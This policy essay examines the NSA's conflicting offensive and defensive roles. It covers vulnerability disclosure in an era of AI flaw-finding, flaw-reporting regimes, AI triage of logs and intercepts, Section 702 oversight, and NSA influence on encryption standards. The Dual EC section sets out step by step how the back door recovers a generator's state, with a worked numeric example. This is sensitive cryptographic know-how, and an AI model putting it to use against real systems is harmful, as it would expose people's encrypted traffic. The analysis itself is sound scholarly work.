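If the NSA reports the header flaw, the submarine company may patch its server within days, while a hospital may take eight months. For nearly all of that time, anyone with a capable AI model can use the patch to find the flaw and attack the hospital. The hospital might be safer that year if the agency kept the flaw secret.

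But secrecy protects the hospital only while nobody else finds the flaw. Suppose the hospital will replace its mail server in three years. If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 5.7 per cent a year, the chance over those three years is 16 per cent, so secrecy will usually spare the hospital. At 50 per cent a year, the chance is 88 per cent, and the hospital will probably face the same dangerous months of slow patching later, perhaps after a period in which attackers had the flaw and no patch existed. Slow patching is therefore a good reason to withhold a flaw only if others are unlikely to find it, which rules out flaws that a model on sale can find.

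The software's maker may also be slow to fix flaws. By mid-May, Microsoft had not patched most of the serious flaws that Mythos had found in its popular products. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, then the important ones in August, and then about 300 moderate ones. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that this order may underestimate the risk, because an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious one. ProPublica could not establish whether hackers had exploited any particular flaw that Mythos found.

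A flaw in Microsoft's private queue is less exposed than a published one because attackers have no patch to study. The Linux kernel project no longer gives that protection to flaws found with AI. Its guidance treats them as already public, and Torvalds wrote that they are "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported. If he is right, an agency gains little by withholding such a flaw.

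An agency can partly check how likely others are to find a flaw it wants to keep by running models that anyone can buy on the program, without hints, and counting how often they report the flaw. If they find it in one run out of ten, someone else will probably find it soon. If they miss it in several hundred runs, the lower rediscovery rates from 2017 may still be a fair guide, but only until someone releases a better model. In 2026 Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in two months.

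## Whether data given for defence is used for surveillance

Companies and researchers report flaws to governments to get them fixed, and companies under attack hand over logs and network traffic so that an agency can find the intruder. If officials use this material to spy, the people who supply it may stop sharing it, which would weaken defence even if the spying is lawful.

### Reports of unpatched flaws

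A report of an unpatched flaw helps an attacker almost as much as it helps the software's maker. The danger of a reporting scheme therefore depends on whether reports arrive before the patch, who can read them, and what those readers are allowed to do with them.

China's scheme gives its intelligence officers the most data on flaws. Since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. They must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics. Few makers can write and test a patch in two days, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw before it is fixed. The rule also bars people from giving details of unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership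 with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in common logging software, to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The industry ministry shares them with China's national response team for network emergencies. That team's partners include a company that has worked for the military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service.

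This is good evidence that Chinese spies can read the reports, but not that they have used any in attacks. Microsoft argued in 2022 that they probably had, because it saw Chinese state hackers use more zero-days in the rule's first year. The timing is consistent with that, but the hackers also find flaws themselves and buy them, and Microsoft did not publicly trace an attack to a particular report.

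The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty, which began on 11 September 2026. A maker must report a flaw only if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has already used it. The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the notice to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

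In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft of this duty. They warned that dozens of government agencies would see an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, that some governments might use it for intelligence, and that hackers would try to steal it. They asked lawmakers to ban intelligence and offensive uses, and to require reports only after a fix was out.

The final act requires the 72-hour notice to give only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and it lets the national team delay passing the notice on if wider sharing would be risky. These safeguards limit how many people see the notice and what they learn from it, but they do not stop the first national team from telling its own country's spies. Limiting reports to flaws that criminals already exploit may protect people more. Such flaws are less valuable to a spy service because defenders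 are looking for them and a patch is probably on its way.

### Gold Eagle

The American scheme, Gold Eagle, is voluntary. The White House launched it on 14 July under section 2(d) of the June 2026 executive order on AI and security, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The clause, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, calls for a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", so that two teams don't search the same code. The clearinghouse is also supposed to find and confirm flaws itself and help distribute patches.

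Reports enter through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software there sorts and ranks them, and the institute's coordination centre can contact the maker. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, states that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse, and that confirmed flaws go to software makers, system operators and federal agencies.

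The NSA's role is unclear. The White House's launch statement (2026) does not mention the agency, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and "federal agencies" could include it. The NSA also publicly supports disclosure. The day after the launch, it joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in issuing guidance that Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) links to a wider federal emphasis on coordinated disclosure. That guidance advises others on reporting flaws, but does not restrict what the NSA may do with the reports it sees.

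No published rule written for Gold Eagle appears to bar the NSA from using a report to break into a foreign network. The closest thing to a bar is an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats and flaws. The act lists the government's permitted uses of that information: protecting systems, identifying threats and their sources, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a hacking group's server to identify its members might fit one of these uses, but reading a foreign ministry's mail to learn its negotiating position does not easily fit any of them.

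The act probably covers Gold Eagle reports. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official said the act makes the clearinghouse possible, and a government that relies on the act's protections would struggle to argue that its limits don't apply. But the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Its limits continue to apply to information that companies shared while it was in force. If the act lapsed, protection for later reports would depend on companies' contracts with Gold Eagle.

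| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Every flaw a supplier learns of in its products | Only flaws that attackers have used | None |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | None |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA | VINCE, at Carnegie Mellon |
| Access by spies | A Ministry of State Security office has it | Depends on the country | Unpublished, but the Pentagon is a manager |
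| Ban on offensive use by the state | None | None | None of its own, though the 2015 act limits uses |

Offensive use can do harm even if the maker also gets the report. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to find the header flaw in the mail server and reports it to Gold Eagle. The maker releases a patch 60 days later, and the foreign ministry takes the average 243 days to install it. An NSA official who read the report on the first day could write an exploit that same day and read the ministry's mail for about 300 days without delaying the patch.

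But the exploit could leak, or the ministry could capture it and use it against the hospitals. The agency would also benefit from every day the report sat in a queue. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. An agency that benefits from the delay has less reason to ask Congress for more analysts, though nobody has shown that an agency would slow the queue on purpose.

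The bank can also avoid the problem by reporting the flaw only to the maker. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that anyone will report flaws to the clearinghouse first. The risk of theft gives companies another reason to stay away, since Moussouris calls a store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot". When the clearinghouse launched, officials were still developing a way to distribute flaws without leaks.

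A published promise would address part of this worry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already says it will disclose anything reported to it. Gold Eagle could include a similar promise in its terms, along with a ban on using reports before the flaws are patched. The NSA would lose only some short-lived exploits, which it would also lose if companies stopped reporting.

### How AI sorting changes the value of logs

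When the submarine company sends the NSA its server logs, most of the lines have nothing to do with the intruder. They record engineers opening files, suppliers asking about delivery dates and officials abroad arranging visits. Before a company shares anything, the 2015 act requires it to remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to a threat. But during an attack, the company may not know which details are unrelated, because the intruder could be using anyone's account.

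Until recently, an agency had little use for the unrelated lines because sorting them took too long. AI models sort them quickly. A model first puts the material into a common format by translating messages, transcribing calls and converting logs from different machines. It then works out which records concern the same person, so that a login name, a telephone number and a private email address are all matched to one foreign official. Next it links people, for example when this official writes to a certain engineer a few days before each contract meeting. Finally, it ranks the results against a question that an analyst types in ordinary language.

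A defender might search network logs for accounts that behaved strangely last Tuesday, while a spy might search the same logs for foreign officials who know about a sonar contract. Only this last step differs, so a defender who prepares the logs properly has also completed most of the steps needed for spying. A rule that only forbids collecting data for surveillance would not prevent this reuse, because it requires no new collection.

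The gain is larger for intercepted communications, where there is more to read. Suppose an agency holds a million messages, of which 100 matter. At a minute each, one analyst working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to read them all. If a model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, the analyst has 10,089 messages to read, which takes about a month of full-time work.

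The agency has saved 99 per cent of the labour and missed ten useful messages. But fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged messages matters, so the analyst spends most of the month reading the mail of people who are of no interest. A better model would flag fewer of their messages, and would also make it practical to search far larger collections for weaker reasons.

David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, described the same attraction in September 2026. "Volume has always been a problem," he said, according to Defense One, adding that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", or sort more material by urgency. He was talking about the data the NSA takes in, including intercepted messages, and did not say that analysts would search data from companies the agency defends. But because both missions meet in his directorate, the two kinds of data would have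 to be kept apart by rules rather than by organisational separation.

In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said a human would always need to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce to make sure the agency was complying with the law, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, bans unlawful surveillance with AI.

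Human checks are useful, but they take time that triage is meant to save. In the example above, checking every flagged message three times would take more than 500 hours. People who expect the model to be right may also start to skim. A reviewer who reads a model's summary of the sonar contract can see whether the summary names an American, but may not see that the model drew on the submarine company's logs, or that nobody should have asked the question. To catch these problems, the agency needs a check before the search and a record of what the model read as well as what it wrote.

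### Purpose limits, retention limits and audit

A purpose limit allows an agency to use data only for the reason it received it, or for a few other listed reasons, such as those in the 2015 act. Such limits let defenders keep what they need and are easy for a company's lawyers to understand, but they are weak when the permitted purpose is broad. For example, "identifying a threat" can justify finding out who an intruder is, then who the intruder works for, and then what that employer plans to do next.

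A retention limit requires an agency to delete data after a set time. Under its published procedures for Section 702, the NSA may generally keep the messages it obtains from American companies for up to five years, and longer if they are encrypted and it is still trying to read them. Keeping messages for five years mattered less when analysts could read only a small part of the archive. A message from early 2022 that nobody opened may still be there for AI models to read in late 2026. Deletion protects people even from officials who would break the other rules, but it also makes defence harder, because intruders can hide in a network for months and investigators use old logs to find out when they arrived.

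Audit means recording who searched for what and having someone else read the record. It cannot undo an improper search, but it deters officials who expect to be caught and produces the figures that outsiders need. Audit is weaker with AI because it depends on what counts as a search. Section 702 defined a query as using one or more terms to retrieve communications, which clearly covers an agent who types in an American's name. But if a model reads an entire archive to answer a question about sonar and mentions the same American in its answer, the agent has learned as much without typing the name. Unless the rules treat that as a query about the American, the official count of queries could fall while officials learn more.

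The three limits would work best together for the submarine company's logs. The NSA could store the logs apart from its intercepts, use them only to investigate the intrusion, delete them a year after the case closes, and let an outside inspector see every search, including searches by models. An analyst who spotted a valuable foreign contact in the logs could not pursue it. The NSA would lose some intelligence, but probably not much, since it could still target the same contact through its ordinary collection if it learned of them another way.

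### Section 702 after its expiry date

The limits on intercepted messages rest on Section 702, a law that has lapsed. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress first extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate would not take up. The next day both chambers agreed to another 45 days, the House by 261 votes to 111, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In June the House voted against a further extension. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, EPIC, a privacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing votes on reforms it supports, such as those in three bipartisan Senate bills.

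The law lapsed on 12 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, as long as collection continues under the surveillance court's March approval, the court can still supervise the programme and companies are still protected from lawsuits. A company could challenge an order, and some lawmakers feared that it might stop supplying messages while a court decided. According to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, the surveillance court held in 2008 that orders under a similar law remained in force after the law expired, and people on all sides of the dispute expect such challenges to fail.

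In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations opposed that route and asked for a warrant to be required before any search for an American's private messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, and even a warrant requirement would not protect foreigners.

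If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out in March 2027, the government might try to continue the surveillance another way. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could leave out the yearly court review, so letting the law expire would not necessarily protect people more than renewing it.

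### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews counterterrorism surveillance and can see classified records. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. In early 2025 President Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued over their removal. A federal judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that ruling in July. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter* (Cato Institute, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (WSGR Data Advisor, *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows*, 2026). This makes the board members'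 case harder, because the commission's members had been among the best-protected officials in the government. The appeal still seemed to be open in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

Even if the two men won, the board would still have too few members. The order of the U.S. District Court (2025) shows that one of them could have served only until 29 January 2026. The other would join Williams on a board of two, one short of the three it needs. The president would have to nominate someone else, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

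The board's staff still publish reports. In April 2026 they concluded that Section 702 remained valuable and that the 2024 reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that the FBI was now searching for Americans too rarely and might miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that critics at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology dismissed the report as the work of one member. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024. The report is legitimate under those rules, but the board had no other member who might have dissented.

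According to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026), the staff put compliance with the rules for choosing targets above 99.8 per cent. If that rate applied to the 349,823 targets in 2025, up to about 700 would have been mistakes. The rate covers only the choice of targets, while most of the known misuse happened later, when officials searched data the agencies had already collected.

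Other checks remain. The surveillance court still reviews the rules, and it must now hear from outside lawyers at each yearly renewal. FBI agents need a supervisor's approval to search for an American, except in emergencies, and political appointees may not give that approval, according to a newspaper editorial that the Senate Republican Leader (2026) circulated. Both checks happen largely in secret. The board mattered because it could read the secret record and tell the public what it found.

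### What officials have admitted and what critics suspect

The FBI has acknowledged that its staff improperly searched Section 702 messages for people connected with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania also lists improper searches for members of Congress, journalists, a state judge and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. Its list includes searches by NSA staff for women on dating apps and for a tenant of a rental property.

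These cases show that officials with access to a large archive sometimes use it for political investigations or private curiosity, despite rules against both. The FBI was responsible for most of the cases, and all of them involve intercepted messages rather than logs or flaw reports that a company gave an agency for defence.

The FBI's searches for Americans have since become much rarer. It reported 119,383 in 2022, more than 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 rules and the changes before them probably explain much of the fall. The totals do not show how many of the remaining searches were proper, and one improper search for a senator may do more damage than a thousand searches for victims of a hacking group. Nextgov reports that requests to reveal Americans' names in intelligence reports rose sharply, though officials often make such requests to warn victims.

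The evidence of recent abuse is weaker. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues in June that the Trump administration was already abusing Section 702. He wrote that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but these searches can be lawful, for example when a foreign service is trying to hack a politician. Wyden described the surveillance court's latest findings in a classified letter, so the public cannot judge whether they support him, though senators can. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the government in April to publish the court's March order, but it had not done so by early December.

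Some suspect that the NSA uses data given for defence for surveillance, but no public case shows that it has done so with a company's logs or a Gold Eagle report. The agency has the motive, and AI increasingly gives it the means. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because a company would have no way of noticing. It sees only the logs it sends and the warnings it receives. If an address in those logs later became a surveillance target, the record of why would be classified.

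## Whether a spy agency can be trusted to help set encryption standards

A company that takes the NSA's advice on encryption, like one that sends the agency its logs, can't see what else the NSA wants from the exchange. But bad advice leaves more evidence than misused logs do, because anyone can study a published standard for decades. Outsiders now know enough about several of the NSA's contributions to judge them.

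The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, writes the encryption standards for unclassified government systems. Companies around the world use them too, so a weakness in one standard can end up in thousands of products. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA.

### DES, a stronger cipher with a shorter key

In the 1970s NIST's predecessor wanted a cipher that civilian agencies and banks could share. IBM submitted one, the NSA assessed it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Critics were suspicious of its short 56-bit key and of the tables it used to swap small groups of bits for others. IBM had changed those tables, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the new ones.

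The tables turned out to be good. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes. If some results are much more common than others, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. DES resisted this attack far better than similar ciphers did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, revealed that IBM had known of the attack in 1974, chosen the tables to resist it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which also knew of it. A history that the NSA later declassified gives the agency part of the credit for the tables, though Coppersmith gave more of it to IBM.

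According to the same history, the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed a 48-bit key would have lasted about 13 minutes, and a 64-bit key more than a year and a half.

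Both choices suit an agency with two missions. Good tables protected American banks from any rival that knew the secret attack, while a short key left DES open to anyone who could afford enough computers, which in 1977 probably meant the NSA and very few others. Supporters of a single agency can fairly cite the tables as a case where people who knew how to break ciphers helped strengthen one. But the NSA's advantage in computing power was bound to shrink, and banks kept using DES for decades.

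### How the Dual_EC_DRBG back door works

Software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A computer gathers a little physical randomness, for example from the timing of events, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator uses a secret number, called its state, to calculate each output and then the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

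Some of a generator's outputs are public. When a browser connects to a website, the server sends it some random bytes unencrypted, and may then use the same generator to make the connection's secret key. A good generator must therefore prevent anyone from working out its state from an output.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. As with the certificates in the 2020 Windows flaw, nobody has a practical way to reverse the multiplication of a point by a number. If the state is *s*, the generator outputs x(*s*Q) without its first 16 bits, and its next state is x(*s*P), where x(A) is the first coordinate of a point A.

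The back door is a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Whoever knows *d* can proceed as follows:

1. See one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the full x(*s*Q).
2. Put that number into the equation of the curve to get the second coordinate. This gives either the point *s*Q or its mirror image, −*s*Q.
3. Multiply the point by *d*. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P. The mirror image gives −*s*P, which has the same first coordinate.
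4. Read off that first coordinate, x(*s*P), which is the next state. A wrong guess in the first step shows up when the predictions fail to match what the server sends next.

This example uses a tiny curve and ignores the missing bits. The curve is *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, and Q is (5, 1). A designer who picks *d* = 3 publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, the output is the first coordinate of 2Q, which is 6, and the next state is the first coordinate of 2P, which is 16. The designer sees only the 6. Putting *x* = 6 into the equation gives *y* = 3 or *y* = 14, and tripling either point gives a point whose first coordinate is 16. That is the new state, so the designer can predict the next output, the first coordinate of 16Q, which is 10. The real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, too many for anyone to find *d* by trial and error.

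### Why the sabotage charge holds for Dual EC

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how this generator became a standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate *d*. Johnson wrote that the NSA had vetoed a safer way to choose Q, which would have left nobody with such a key, and had barred him from discussing it publicly.

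NIST published the standard in June 2006, although Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and a Norwegian researcher had shown that its output was not quite random. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the attack. NIST answered that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised them not to, and products that used their own points could not get government certification.

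In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. The NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software library.

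Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, gave the fullest defence in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before. Nobody outside the NSA knows its *d*, so the researchers replaced P and Q in several products with points of their own. A small cluster of computers broke connections made with one version of RSA's library in about two and a half seconds, and with another in at most about an hour. Connections made with Microsoft's software took up to three hours.

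No public document contains *d*, so there is no strict proof that the NSA kept it. But sabotage, unlike George's account, explains why the agency blocked a safer Q, why certification required the agency's own points, and why it paid RSA to use a generator that it expected nobody to want.

### The intruder who changed Juniper's lock

The NSA calls weaknesses that "nobody but us" can exploit "NOBUS". Dual EC looks like a good example because, as far as anyone knows, it was safe against people without *d*. The agency had openly sought this kind of access in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could recover.

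Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the software in its devices for virtual private networks, which carry a company's encrypted traffic between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software. In 2008 Juniper had added Dual EC with its own value of Q. A second generator should have hidden Dual EC's output, but it never ran because of a programming error. The same release lengthened a public random value from 20 bytes to 32, which made it long enough for the attack, which needs at least 26.

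In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. From then until December 2015, the company's official releases let the intruder, who presumably knew the matching *d*, decrypt the traffic of customers, including the federal government. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it would have revealed the change. Juniper's first fix restored its own Q. The company has never explained how it generated that Q, and Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*.

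The case weakens the idea that a back door is safe as long as its owner guards the secret. The intruder only had to change one number in software that already contained the mechanism, and didn't need to steal anyone's *d*.

### What NIST changed

NIST is already separate from the NSA, so Dual EC counts against the idea that separation solves the problem. The law required NIST to consult the NSA but not to follow its advice. But in an early draft of the standard, Kelsey had marked a passage on generators like Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". A civilian agency that lacks the expertise to check a spy agency's advice adds little to that advice except its own reputation.

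NIST recommended against Dual EC within days of the 2013 reports and later removed it from the standard. In 2014 an outside panel urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and make decisions independently of the NSA. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing standards, which included more public review, and explained how it works with the NSA.

A more important safeguard was open competition, which NIST had already used around 2000 to replace DES. In 2016 it asked cryptographers worldwide for methods that could withstand a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, will break most of the public-key encryption in use. The entrants published their designs and spent years attacking one another's. Salz (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, called this a key difference from Dual EC and said he hadn't heard anyone call the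 process anything but open. Stephen Farrell (2025) replied that he was amazed so many academics had accepted a NIST competition so soon after the scandal.

They did accept it, and Kostyuk and Landau (2022) say NIST is still a successful international supplier of strong cryptography. An open competition lets people use a standard without trusting whoever runs the competition, as long as enough people have tried to break the standard. But it doesn't protect against a weakness that the NSA knows about and everyone else has missed, as almost everyone missed differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s.

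### The curves that turned out to be innocent

Dual EC made people re-examine the NSA's older contributions. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet came to rely on, especially P-256. Each curve has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns a number called a seed into *b*. The NSA supplied the seeds and never said where they came from.

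The hash stops a designer from choosing *b* directly, but not from trying one seed after another. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, studied how much work this would take for an attacker who knows of a weakness in certain curves that the public thinks are safe. If one curve in a million has the weakness, the attacker has to try about a million seeds, and the seed that works looks as random as the others. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says cryptographers suspected the curves "not without reason", given what the NSA had done with Dual EC.

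The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. He said he had forgotten the wording, and he died in 2023. People spent years guessing at it, and a group of cryptographers offered a bounty. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that one of the company's models had found how the seeds were made. Someone at the NSA had instead started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the time on the computer's clock and tried its outputs in order until one gave a valid curve.

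Filippo Valsorda, who had organised the bounty, wrote his own program and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256 is the 1,842nd that the generator produces when it starts from 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026) calculated in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* how many choices the NSA might have had. If it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves generated from that starting time, it had about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. The best-known theory of how it might have rigged the curves required about 2⁷⁰ choices.

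A billion choices would still be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion, but outsiders have found no such weakness in more than 25 years. The finding also doesn't rule out a flaw common to all elliptic curves. About half the seeds that pass the known checks are not among the published ones, which remains unexplained. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to account for this. He now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, although both are due for retirement.

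### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. It then proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO had adopted Dual EC in 2005, after the American delegation objected to a draft without it and supplied a 153-page replacement.

This time other countries resisted. Reuters reported in September 2017 that delegates from allies including Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency withdrew all but the strongest versions, and the committee rejected those too in April 2018. Several delegates complained that the NSA had not properly explained its design choices. Public analysts had found no practical attack on the full ciphers after years of study, and they still haven't. Another ISO committee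 accepted both ciphers for radio tags later in 2018.

The delegates had evidence against the ciphers' designer but none against the ciphers. Their decision was still reasonable, because ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, and when two ciphers seem equally good, it makes sense to pick the one whose designer has no motive to sabotage it.

### Whether to keep the old encryption under the new

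The current dispute concerns ML-KEM, a winner of NIST's post-quantum competition. Two computers use it to agree on a secret key over an open line. Most early users run it in a hybrid with an older elliptic-curve method, mixing the two secrets into one key. According to *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), formal analysis shows that a hybrid stays secure as long as either part is unbroken. The document specifies how to use ML-KEM alone in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has argued over the document for more than a year.

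Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the Dual EC history and designed a rival to the NIST curves, leads the opposition. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), he accuses the NSA of spending money to build a market for weakened cryptography, as it did with Dual EC, while quietly using something stronger for the data it cares about. Nico Williams (2025), on the same mailing list as Salz, points out that Bernstein claims only that ML-KEM might be weak, not that it is weak or has a back door.

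ML-KEM has no obvious place for a back door like the one in Dual EC, because each user generates the numbers corresponding to Dual EC's fixed P and Q afresh from a random seed. A mathematical weakness is a more serious possibility. In 2019, in an example that iang (2025) quotes from Bernstein, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of an elliptic curve and SIKE, another entrant in the competition. Three years later two Belgian researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, but anyone who had recorded the test traffic would still have had to break the elliptic curve to read it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK in 60 hours of work. HAWK, a candidate for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review.

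Supporters of publication reply that the document only tells people how to use ML-KEM alone if they choose to. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, made this case to an opponent who called ML-KEM alone a "single-lock option". The IETF's registry marks the method "N", which means the IETF hasn't said whether it is suitable. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) explains that some buyers need the option because their procurement rules call for ML-KEM alone. The NSA doesn't require hybrids for national security systems because it considers ML-KEM strong enough, so if the agency is wrong or lying, it has put American secrets at risk too.

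The two sides also disagree about how much of a burden a hybrid adds. A hybrid means more code to maintain, and another migration when the older method becomes useless. It adds very little data, though: the first message carries 1,184 bytes of key material for the middle-sized version of ML-KEM and 1,216 for the hybrid. John Mattsson of Ericsson told the working group that some network equipment drops messages too long for a single packet, and that only the smallest version of ML-KEM, at 800 bytes, reliably fits. A hybrid of that version would need only 832 bytes and would also fit, but the IETF hasn't standardised one.

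Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message must stay secret for 20 years, and in that time there is a 40 per cent chance that someone breaks the elliptic curve and, independently, a 5 per cent chance that someone breaks ML-KEM. The risk of exposure is 40 per cent with the curve alone, 5 per cent with ML-KEM alone, and 2 per cent with a hybrid that uses both. Most of the gain comes from adopting ML-KEM at all, so a long dispute over whether to keep the curve alongside it could do more harm, by delaying adoption, than the wrong choice would. Still, the hybrid cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 2 for only 32 extra bytes, so it is the better default for now.

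AI may change both risks. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports new theoretical results on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM, but these results don't threaten current systems. The older layer could be at greater risk if some experts are right about which methods the NSA meant when it warned in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use.

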